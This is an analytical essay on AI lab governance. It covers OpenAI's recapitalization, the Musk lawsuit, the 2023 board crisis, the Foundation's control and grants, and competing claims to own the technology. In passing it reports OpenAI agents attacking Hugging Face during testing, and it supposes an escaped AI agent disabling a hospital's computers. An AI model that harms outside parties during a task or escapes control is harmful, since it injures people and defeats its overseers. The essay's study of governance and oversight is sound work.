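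Critics doubt that attorneys general have the staff or the will to supervise a company worth more than a trillion dollars. *Holt* supports that doubt, because the attorney general declined to act and the justices thought he had applied the wrong test. The consumer group Public Citizen had to ask Bonta more than once to investigate OpenAI, and it used Musk's allegations to support a second request in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Attorneys general also answer to voters, and a state that benefits from a large AI industry may not want to drive it away.

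The two attorneys general have done better since 2024 than this argument predicts. They won real concessions before letting the recapitalization proceed, and Bonta sued the company within about a year of it. So far, though, he has sued only over a danger that would have justified action against any lab.

The argument against letting private parties sue is that those with enough money to do so are often competitors. Musk owns xAI, a rival lab, and had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets while suing it. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he appeared to admit at trial that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train its own. Court supervision of every OpenAI release would have benefited his company. Meta, another rival, did not sue, but The Markup (2025) reported that it asked Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion. Meta warned that startups could otherwise enjoy a charity's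 tax advantages until they began to make money.

Meta's point about taxes is reasonable, even coming from a competitor. Musk's lawsuit also served the public by bringing out testimony about the 2019 transfer and the profit cap, as well as Microsoft's private doubts. OpenAI had not volunteered these facts, no official had brought them out, and the attorneys general have published little of what they learned in their own reviews.

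Relator status provides some of this benefit with less risk of abuse. A relator can supply the lawyers and the money, while the attorney general decides whether the case serves the public and can reject a plaintiff who is trying to promote a business. California objected to Musk largely because he wanted the assets for himself. A nonprofit group that sold no AI and asked for all the money to go to the charity would not face that objection.

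## Has mission-based governance changed what the labs do?

A charity that controls a company can act on its mission without going to court. The OpenAI nonprofit's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when four directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, but four days later the board agreed to take him back. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

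### Why the dismissal lasted four days

Helen Toner, one of the four, said soon afterwards that the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit she described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. Another director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

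Greg Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning and feared that employees would leave in large numbers. He offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

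The employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the board dismissed Altman, investors began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. After he returned, a sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares could have lost all of it if the board had not reinstated him.

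Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its existing models, so if it had hired the staff, it could have continued much of the work itself. The nonprofit would have kept control of a company with almost no employees. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

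Sutskever's reversal shows how strong this pressure was. He had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet he signed the letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. A director who still thought the dismissal was right could reasonably decide that insisting on it would leave the charity with no lab to control.

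But this was not a straightforward contest between safety and profit. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the crisis, said the review had found "simply a breakdown in trust". He said the board's concerns had not been about product safety, security or OpenAI's finances (OODA Loop, 2024). The employees may also have sincerely believed that losing Altman would harm the mission, but because they held shares, it is impossible to tell how many did.

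The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They did not realize that firing him would "destabilize" the company, according to Gerut (2024). A board that had warned Microsoft and explained itself to the staff might have kept more support. Employees would have much less reason to leave over a delayed model than over the removal of a popular chief executive just before they could sell their shares. The failure in 2023 therefore casts more doubt on the OpenAI Foundation's power to dismiss directors and managers than on its power to halt a release.

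### How a company drifts towards profit

A company can abandon a social aim even when most of its owners share it. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this "amoral drift". In their model, a company chooses between a clean way of working and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. Let *P* be the extra profit from the dirty way, *D* the damage it does, and *w* the weight an owner gives to that damage, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (counting it in full). An owner votes for the clean way if *wD* is greater than *P*. The size of her holding doesn't matter, because she counts both the profit and the damage in proportion to her shares.

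Suppose the clean way earns $100 million, and the dirty way earns $130 million but does $60 million of damage. Society is better off with the clean way, which is worth $100 million overall, compared with $70 million for the dirty way. An owner votes for the clean way if *w* is more than 30/60, or one half. If most owners care that much and vote on the question directly, the company stays clean.

Now a bidder offers $120 million for all the shares, planning to run the company the dirty way. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company can sell her $10,000 stake for $12,000. She knows her decision almost certainly won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the damage, and she sells. If the others reason the same way, the bidder gets the company and makes $10 million.

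Directors who want to keep control can prevent such a bid by choosing the dirty way themselves. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximize share value, so the drift can happen without a bidder. Everyone in the example has followed the rules and still cares about the damage.

Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including a commitment in the company's charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic use versions of all three.

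### Employees and suppliers with shares

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that these defences protect the labs from ordinary shareholders when they should protect them from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in a lab's profits and also provide something it cannot easily replace. OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft could halt the lab's work, while an ordinary shareholder can only vote or sell.

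Being paid in shares also changes what employees and suppliers want. An employee who earns only a salary usually prefers a stable employer, and a supplier paid in cash wants a customer that will not go bankrupt. A riskier strategy becomes more attractive to both if they stand to receive a share of very large future profits. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash, and AI labs need particularly expensive people and computers.

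This explanation fits November 2023 well, but by the chapter's own account it is partly a guess. It also makes employees seem more alike than they are. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have been asking for a bigger say on safety, and that employees of both companies and of Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Employees who can shut down a lab to protect their shares could use the same power to stop a dangerous project, if enough of them agreed.

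OpenAI's old profit caps may not have helped safety much. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues on the website of the research network ECGI that investors who care only about money support safety mainly when it raises the value of their shares, for example by preventing a scandal or a lawsuit. An investor whose returns are capped gains less from that increase. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion now and adds $5 billion to a lab's value later. Investors who have almost reached their cap would bear some of the cost and receive little of the gain, so they might oppose a programme that uncapped investors would support.

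The chapter's main suggestion is to give employees more shares if the lab meets its safety goals, usually measured over three years. This would work best for failures that show up quickly, such as a biased product. A researcher could receive all her shares long before a more serious danger appeared. Whoever measured safety would also have great influence over employees' pay.

The chapter also considers loans that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. Existing owners would then hold a smaller percentage of the company, so abandoning the mission would cost them money. But such loans pay low interest, and few lenders would accept that for the amounts a frontier lab needs.

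### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Google DeepMind has nearly the same stated mission as OpenAI and Anthropic, to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but it belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, Alphabet. If special governance structures change what labs do, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from Google DeepMind.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI and the public interest, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares the three companies' legal structures with their conduct (*Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). She concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their structure. She attributes this largely to the cost of building AI, which keeps labs dependent on investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months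 of 2026.

She expects stock market listings to weaken the missions further. But in the summary of her findings, *Coming Soon* (2026), she says listings will also give the public some new ways to hold the companies to their promises. Activists can buy shares and pressure the board, and securities law requires listed companies to disclose more.

Three companies are too few to measure how much a special structure helps, although a single clear failure would prove that it does not guarantee good conduct. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money from outsiders. Suppose the need to raise money would increase a lab's risky releases from six a year to ten, but its structure brings them back down to six. A lab with Google's finances and no special structure would also make six, so a researcher comparing the two would find no difference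 and might wrongly conclude that the structure had no effect.

Founders who worry about AI are more likely to choose an unusual structure, so if Anthropic turned out to be more careful than Google, the reason might be its founders' beliefs rather than its structure. Comparing OpenAI with itself before and after October 2025 partly avoids this problem, because the company and most of its leaders stayed the same. However, its models and finances changed enormously over that period.

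### OpenAI's first year under the new structure

Just after the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain wrote that how OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms. A year later, other critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. In May 2026, they had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the boards lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". These critics are campaigners, so their grades are less useful than the facts they collected.

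Critics suggest that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board in September 2026 partly for publicity, because it was facing criticism over its agents' attack on the website Hugging Face in July. The timing is suspicious, but Christiano's background in alignment research makes him a serious choice.

Christiano's arrival has done less to change the balance of the whole board. In May the Foundation had eight directors. Zico Kolter was the only one who did not also sit on the company's board, and he needed four of the others to vote with him for a majority. In July two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, so Kolter and Christiano together still need the votes of four directors who sit on both.

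Some directors also own parts of companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after signing the memorandum of understanding with Bonta, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. According to the *Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that OpenAI has been in talks to buy electricity from. In all, he has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI.

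The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings alone do not prove that, because OpenAI may have paid a fair price and those directors may have stayed out of the decisions. Taylor promised in 2024 to step aside whenever the business of his company, Sierra, might overlap with OpenAI's. But these interests create a conflict that the usual argument about mission and profit omits. A director with shares in a chipmaker gains when OpenAI buys more chips, even if the purchase is bad for both the charity and OpenAI's other shareholders. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

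### Safety decisions since October 2025

A halted release would be the best evidence that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has changed what OpenAI does, but outsiders might never hear about one. The committee could ask for changes before OpenAI announces a launch date, and a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to publicize a dangerous model. The six latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's home page, from August and September 2026, cover its programmes, recruitment and Christiano's appointment, and none is about a decision on a model.

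The attorneys general should know more, because their agreements with OpenAI require private meetings as well as public reporting. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet twice a year, and senior executives of the company at least every three months. At these meetings, the officials can ask whether the committee has ever delayed a release, and why.

A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the harm happened during testing, before any release. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face, so it is reasonable to ask whether the Foundation has met that requirement. Not For Private Gain had warned in November 2025 that the committee would need substantial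 resources to be effective.

The legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract on LexBlog. He mainly criticizes how OpenAI used public benefit law, but the phrase also fits this case.

The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of closing four safety teams since the recapitalization. But it describes closures spread over about two years, so some must have happened under the old structure. The last of the four, the Preparedness team, closed shortly before the Hugging Face attack. That is worrying, though a company can close a team and have its staff continue the work elsewhere.

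After the attack, OpenAI disclosed other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. It also urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics rightly answer that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary, but by asking for binding rules, the company is at least inviting the state to limit its freedom. It is hard to give the mission much credit for this, because any lab in the same trouble might have done the same.

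### The Foundation's grants

OpenAI's executives have called the Foundation one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. At the time of the recapitalization, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", or technical work to reduce the risks of AI. It had earlier promised $50 million to community organizations and other nonprofits. By autumn 2026 it had programmes in life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Its recent projects included public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

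OpenAI gave no timetable for the $25 billion when it announced the commitment. The 5% rule for private foundations would make a charity with $130 billion pay out that much in just under four years, but the Foundation is exempt and could take decades. Once OpenAI's shares trade publicly, the Foundation should be able to raise the money easily. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, selling 2% of the company would raise $25 billion and leave the Foundation with most of its stake.

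These grants could do a great deal of good, but they come from the Foundation's wealth rather than its control of OpenAI, and they don't require OpenAI to run its business differently. Hart and Zingales explain when giving money is enough, in response to the economist Milton Friedman's argument that companies should make money and leave good causes to their owners. They agree with Friedman when money can achieve the same good separately, as with ordinary charitable giving, but disagree when the company's profit and the damage come from the same act. For example, if a shop sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings, spending the profits on gun control may do less good than not selling the magazines.

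Suppose releasing a model early earns OpenAI an extra $500 million and causes $2 billion of damage that nobody can undo. The Foundation's share of the profit would be roughly $120 million. Even if the Foundation spent all of that on AI resilience, the public would have been much better off if the company had waited.

### Has a lab given up money for its mission?

Anthropic is the clearest case. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The dispute ended in severe penalties for the company, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* reports that the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally keeps for foreign entities it considers national security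 threats, and that Anthropic sued.

Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk instead of dropping two restrictions, although it is unclear how much revenue it lost. That decision is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's conclusion that labs resolve every tension in favour of money. A defender of her view could say that the refusal was good for business in the long run, because it may have attracted customers and researchers who dislike military AI. That is possible, but if any sacrifice can count as an investment, no evidence could disprove her claim.

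Anthropic's legal form probably explains little of this decision, because an ordinary company's board could have defended the same refusal as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI to start a lab committed to safety, and they might well have refused under any legal form.

A better test would be a case in which the founders wanted to make money from something and the lab's governance prevented it. For example, the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust, or OpenAI's safety committee, might block a profitable release.

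Even a structure that passed this test might not serve its mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. According to the abstract of their paper on LexBlog, companies had tried this only once before, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They argue that the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. An AI lab could make a similar mistake. If Anthropic turns down a military contract and a less careful lab takes it with no restrictions, Anthropic loses the money without making the public safer.

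## Who has the best claim to own the technology?

OpenAI Group PBC and its subsidiaries hold legal title to nearly all of OpenAI's technology, but whether they deserve it is a separate question. Donors, investors, employees, the public and the people whose writing trained the models can all argue for a larger share of the rights. But they mostly want different rights, so one arrangement could satisfy several of them.

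### The promise to donors and staff

OpenAI's founders said early on that the technology would belong to everyone, and some people made sacrifices for that idea. *Not For Private Gain* quotes Greg Brockman's 2018 answer to the question of who owns the technology: "We think it belongs to everyone." Donors gave cash and received no shares, and researchers turned down other offers. Ilya Sutskever testified that Google had offered him as much as $6 million a year to keep him from joining OpenAI, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. If people gave up that much because of a promise, it seems unfair for those who made it to break it and keep the benefits.

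The claim to the technology depends on what the founders promised, which the court in Musk's case never decided. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyers said there was never a promise to remain a nonprofit forever. The staff's claim is weaker than the donors' because employees received interests in the business from 2019.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The comparison fits the 2019 transfer, when the charity handed over what its staff had made to the for-profit, but it fits the later models badly because the for-profit's own employees built them with investors' money.

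Even a clear promise would not entitle a donor to the technology. Belanger (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* that Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, conceded he had no reason to believe Musk had expected a financial return. If the promise is broken, a donor who expected no profit loses the result he paid for. The natural remedy is to keep the promise by leaving important rights with a body bound to the mission.

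### Musk's $38 million and Microsoft's $13 billion

Legally, a donor receives no shares however much he gives, while an investor receives whatever its contract provides. Microsoft's contracts had brought it shares worth $135 billion by October 2025, ten times what it invested. Even if the technology were divided between Microsoft and Musk in proportion to their money, Musk would get 0.3%, because Microsoft invested about 340 times as much as he gave.

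The ratio is no better as a moral guide, because it ignores timing and contributions other than cash. Musk gave when OpenAI had no products and could not offer investors a share. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told the jury he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "Without me, it would not exist". Wazzan credited him with 50% to 75% of the value of the nonprofit's stake, or up to $109.43 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that this left nothing for the other founders, Microsoft or the scientists who developed ChatGPT. They argued that Musk could recover at most the nominal value of his gifts, according to Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*.

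Musk may be right that OpenAI would not exist without him, but others could say the same. Suppose an AI model is worth $100 billion but would be worth nothing without both its donor and its investor. Each can truthfully claim that the whole $100 billion depended on him. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such a sum by considering every order in which the contributors could arrive and giving each the average of what he adds on arrival. Here, whoever arrives second adds $100 billion, and each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets $50 billion, even if one paid much more than the other.

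The shares change if somebody is replaceable or if somebody else was also needed. If either of two investors would have been enough, the donor's share rises to $67 billion. If either of two donors would have been enough, each donor's share falls to about $17 billion. If Heron also needed its researchers, the donor, the investor and the researchers get a third each. Musk supplied less than a third of OpenAI's donated cash, so under that three-way split his money would earn him about a tenth.

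The dispute over Musk's share is therefore largely about whether OpenAI could have replaced him. His money would have been easier to replace than his reputation. In a post defending its first restructuring plan, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses had each given the nonprofit at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts. Each contribution was worth more than Musk's cash, and Google was the company the founders had set out to beat. But Altman agreed at the trial that Musk had been one of the country's most respected innovators when they discussed creating OpenAI, while he himself had had only modest success, Piedmont Exedra reported.

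### Investors and employees

Almost all of the technology's present value comes from work done since 2019 by people paid with investors' money. The investors took a real risk, because OpenAI had no product and told them they might never see a profit. On a common view of property, people who make something with their own labour and money should own it.

But OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". People who accept capped returns and a mission that outranks them have a strong claim to be paid up to the cap, a weak claim to anything above it, and a weaker claim to control. Altman once said that a successful OpenAI might capture all future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to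 have".

Those who bought shares after October 2025, by contrast, paid for ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Taking those returns away now would break a promise to them, whatever one thinks of the exchange that created the shares.

### The public and the authors of the training data

The public has helped to pay for OpenAI. If Musk deducted the full $38 million he donated at a tax rate of 40%, the government gave up about $15 million in revenue. Governments also paid for much of the science. Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the machine learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, however, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

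But universities published that research for anyone to use, and Google and Anthropic benefited as well. This makes the research a good argument for taxing the whole industry but a poor one for owning a particular lab. The public has a better claim that is specific to OpenAI, because the public is the beneficiary of the charity that started the work. Beneficiaries do not own a charity's property, just as patients do not own a charitable hospital, but they can expect its directors to use the property for them.

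It is also unclear who counts as the public. OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity, but the officials who enforce it answer to voters in California and Delaware. Chesterman cites a United Nations report on some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. It found that seven wealthy countries had joined all of them and more than a hundred countries had joined none. He adds that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about missing out on it. For them, access to the technology may matter more than a vote on its release.

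Authors and programmers have a claim that resembles Musk's, since a language model could not exist without text. The courts have not settled this claim. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from public repositories. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the judges ruled that the programmers had not given enough notice of their theory about AI inputs, so they did not decide whether using the code was wrong.

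A lab needs these authors as a group, but it could remove almost any one author's work and barely change the model. Individual payments would therefore be tiny. If Heron's owner paid 1% of its $1 billion revenue to 10 million authors, each would receive one dollar. A collective fund might be worthwhile, but their contributions give authors little claim to decide when a model is safe.

### Why some organizations have no owners

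Past contributions are a poor guide to how well a lab would run under each possible owner. The Yale law professor Henry Hansmann has a theory that addresses this question for organizations of all kinds. Hansmann's *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) defines owners as the people who have the right both to control a firm and to receive its net earnings. Owners nearly always deal with the firm in another way too, as its lenders, workers, suppliers or customers.

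Dealing with a firm that someone else owns can be expensive. In the early twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertilizer, and commercial producers took advantage of them, so farmers formed cooperatives to make their own. But ownership also has costs, because owners must supervise managers and agree with one another. Let *O* be the cost of ownership by a particular group, and let *C* be the total cost of contracting with the firm under that owner, added up over everyone who deals with it. The efficient owner is the group for which *O* + *C* is smallest.

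Investors are often that group. A company with long-term loans could gamble the money and leave its lenders with the losses, so ownership protects people who supply capital a great deal. They also mostly want the same thing, a financial return, which makes decisions easy. Employees know a firm better than distant shareholders do, but they rarely own large companies, and Hansmann thinks a major reason is that employees' interests differ too much from one another.

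Charities solve another problem. Someone who pays Oxfam to feed people in a famine cannot see whether her money bought any food, so if Oxfam had an owner, he could keep it. Donors are too scattered to run Oxfam themselves, so a ban on distributing profits protects them. According to For Work / Against Work, a website that describes Hansmann's 1996 book on the subject, such ownerless firms ran two-thirds of hospitals and 90% of nongovernmental schools and colleges in the United States.

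OpenAI fitted this pattern in 2015, since no donor could check whether a gift had made AGI better for humanity. ChatGPT fits it less well, because a subscriber can see much of what she is paying for and can switch to a competitor. Hansmann also warns that nonprofits can outlive their purpose. Nonprofit savings banks arose because depositors did not trust commercial banks to keep their money safe for years, and many survived long after regulation and deposit insurance had removed the danger. On this reasoning, investors are sensible owners of a chatbot business.

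### People who never signed a contract

Hansmann's sum covers only people who deal with the firm. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an escaped AI agent may have no contract with the lab, and she cannot inspect its safety tests or bargain over its release dates. Including the costs to people like her can change who has the best claim, as in these invented annual costs for Heron.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Investors own the lab | Users own the lab | A charity with no owners runs it |
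|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising managers and making decisions | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Users' losses from dealing with the lab | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Extra cost of raising capital | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total for those who deal with the lab | 50 | 110 | 70 |
| Expected harm to everyone else | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Total for society | 110 | 140 | 80 |

Investors are the best owners if only the interests of the lab's customers and suppliers count, and the charity is the best owner if everyone's interests count. The charity has higher management costs than the investors because nobody can buy it and replace its managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) calls this insulation from buyouts a "double-edged sword" because it helps managers stick to their purpose but also lets them be inefficient.

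Good regulation could reverse the result again. If government inspectors reduced the harm from the investor-owned lab from $60 million to $10 million, its total would fall to $60 million, and the charity could not match that even if it caused no harm. So people who disagree about ownership may actually disagree about how much harm a lab can do to outsiders and how much of that harm governments can prevent. Limited liability makes the harm a more serious problem, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. Hansmann thinks this rule is arguably inefficient where a firm injures strangers, and that it survives because potential victims cannot organize against it.

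### Could a charity have paid for frontier research?

OpenAI's main argument for giving investors so much is that donations could not pay for AGI, and it is plainly right about the cost of research. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion. Molo suggested at the trial that philanthropists could have provided the money, and pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. That is less than a third of the 2019 estimate, and OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 alone.

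Altman answered Molo, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit", referring to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. His argument is weaker, because it compares donations for research with a claim on the company's future profits. The Foundation cannot buy computers with its shares unless it sells them.

A lab's need for investors' money also does not show that investors must have control or unlimited returns. Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI while the nonprofit was in charge and investors' returns were capped. Later investors may or may not have accepted similar terms, and only they and OpenAI know what each side would have agreed to.

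The argument also depends on OpenAI having to be at the frontier. OpenAI's Charter says it must be, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, but the Charter also counts helping others to build beneficial AGI as success. Not For Private Gain therefore treats the appeal to competition as a claim that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. The campaign doubts this, citing reports that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and broke a promise to give its long-term safety team 20% of its computing power. These are serious charges, but the campaign does not compare OpenAI's record with those of its rivals, and the claim can't be judged without that comparison.

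### A richer charity or a more powerful one?

Taylor is right that the Foundation grows richer as OpenAI succeeds, but that wealth helps the mission only when the Foundation spends it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The Foundation had owned the shares for only two months by then and could not easily sell them, so later years will be a fairer test of its giving.

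Not For Private Gain raises an objection that would apply even to a generous foundation. Its hypothetical example is a charity devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the money on other good causes. If several labs are equally advanced, control of one is less valuable and the comparison is weaker.

In that case, the charity might do better with money. Garrison Lovely suggested in Obsolete that a truly independent charity with $150 billion could lobby for binding safeguards on every lab. Whether he is right depends on how much money can influence governments and on whether the charity's directors would use it against the interests of the company they came from.

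Control would be hard to buy back. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in December 2026, half the company's shares would cost $625 billion, nearly four times the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. Since a charity that sells control may never get it back, the Foundation has a good reason to keep control, which it can still sell later, while nobody knows how large OpenAI's lead will be when it matters.

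### Who can afford to stop?

The safety argument is that control should go to whoever would lose least by halting a dangerous project. Shareholders lose money from a delay, and employees may lose money and their jobs. Someone with no stake in the company can consider the danger without thinking about the share price.

But a person who loses nothing by stopping a model may stop too many. Suppose a medical model would save 10,000 lives a year, with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives, half the number the model would save in a year. The person controlling its release might still block it if the public would blame them for the disaster but not for the patients who died waiting. The right to stop a model should therefore go to someone with a duty to consider its benefits too. Many people would still refuse to risk a disaster on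 that scale, and they have a strong case where the harm might be permanent.

The founders' quarrel in 2017 adds another condition. Musk wanted control of the planned for-profit company, and Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman also said Musk wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Musk had said his control would be temporary.

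Altman's principle is sound, but it applies to him too. Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." Whoever can halt a release needs to be independent of the person who wants to make it.

### Different rights for different claimants

No group has a convincing claim to every right in the technology. If the rights go to different holders, the claims conflict much less.

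| Right | Best claim | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The company, which needs it to sign contracts and sue thieves | A high risk of bankruptcy, when creditors could sell the technology |
| Licence | Partners that paid for one, if the controller can suspend it for safety | Proof that no partner would invest on those terms |
| Access | The public, including people who cannot pay | A model too dangerous to share widely |
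| Control over release, and over who benefits from AGI | A body that the mission binds, independent of management | Regulation that protects outsiders equally well |
| Cash flow | Investors and staff up to the return they were promised, then the charity, with some payment to authors | Proof that capped returns would have stopped the research |

A drawback of dividing the rights, Hansmann notes, is that people who control a firm but have no right to its earnings have little incentive to run it efficiently. To limit this problem, the charity could leave prices, hiring and most products to managers who answer to investors, and keep only the decisions that seriously affect outsiders.

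The harder conflict is between the charity's income and its control of the company, because a delay that costs the company money also costs the charity money as a shareholder. Suppose Heron's charity exchanged its 30% of the company for a guaranteed $60 million a year, the amount it earns now. The charity could then order the delay without losing money, as long as the company could still pay. But if Heron's profits later grew a hundredfold, the charity would still receive $60 million instead of $6 billion.

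## Which other forms of ownership have been proposed or tried?

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* explains that these industrial foundations, which control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk, among others, have no owners or shareholders themselves. Their record is useful evidence of how companies fare under this kind of ownership. Other proposals would leave a lab's technology with a charity, publish it, or let a company keep it while giving the public some of the votes or the money.

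### Foundations that control companies

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, owns its patents. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as the ones other investors can buy. It spends its dividends on research at Danish universities and hospitals.

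This arrangement lets the company raise a lot of outside money. If Novo Nordisk issued only low-vote shares, it could multiply its total number of shares by about 2.7 before the foundation lost its majority of the votes. The foundation would then own a tenth of the company. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell its high-vote shares, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock by a simple majority vote.

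The foundation has also used its power successfully. In October 2025, after it disagreed with Novo Nordisk's board about how quickly to replace directors, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders then elected the foundation's own chair to lead the board. By contrast, the OpenAI nonprofit's dismissal of Altman lasted four days. But investors and staff had little reason to resist the Danish foundation, which wanted a board that would help the company compete in the American market. They might have reacted differently if it had withdrawn a profitable drug.

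Novo Nordisk is only one company, and an unusually successful one. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned firms were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the paper also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms.

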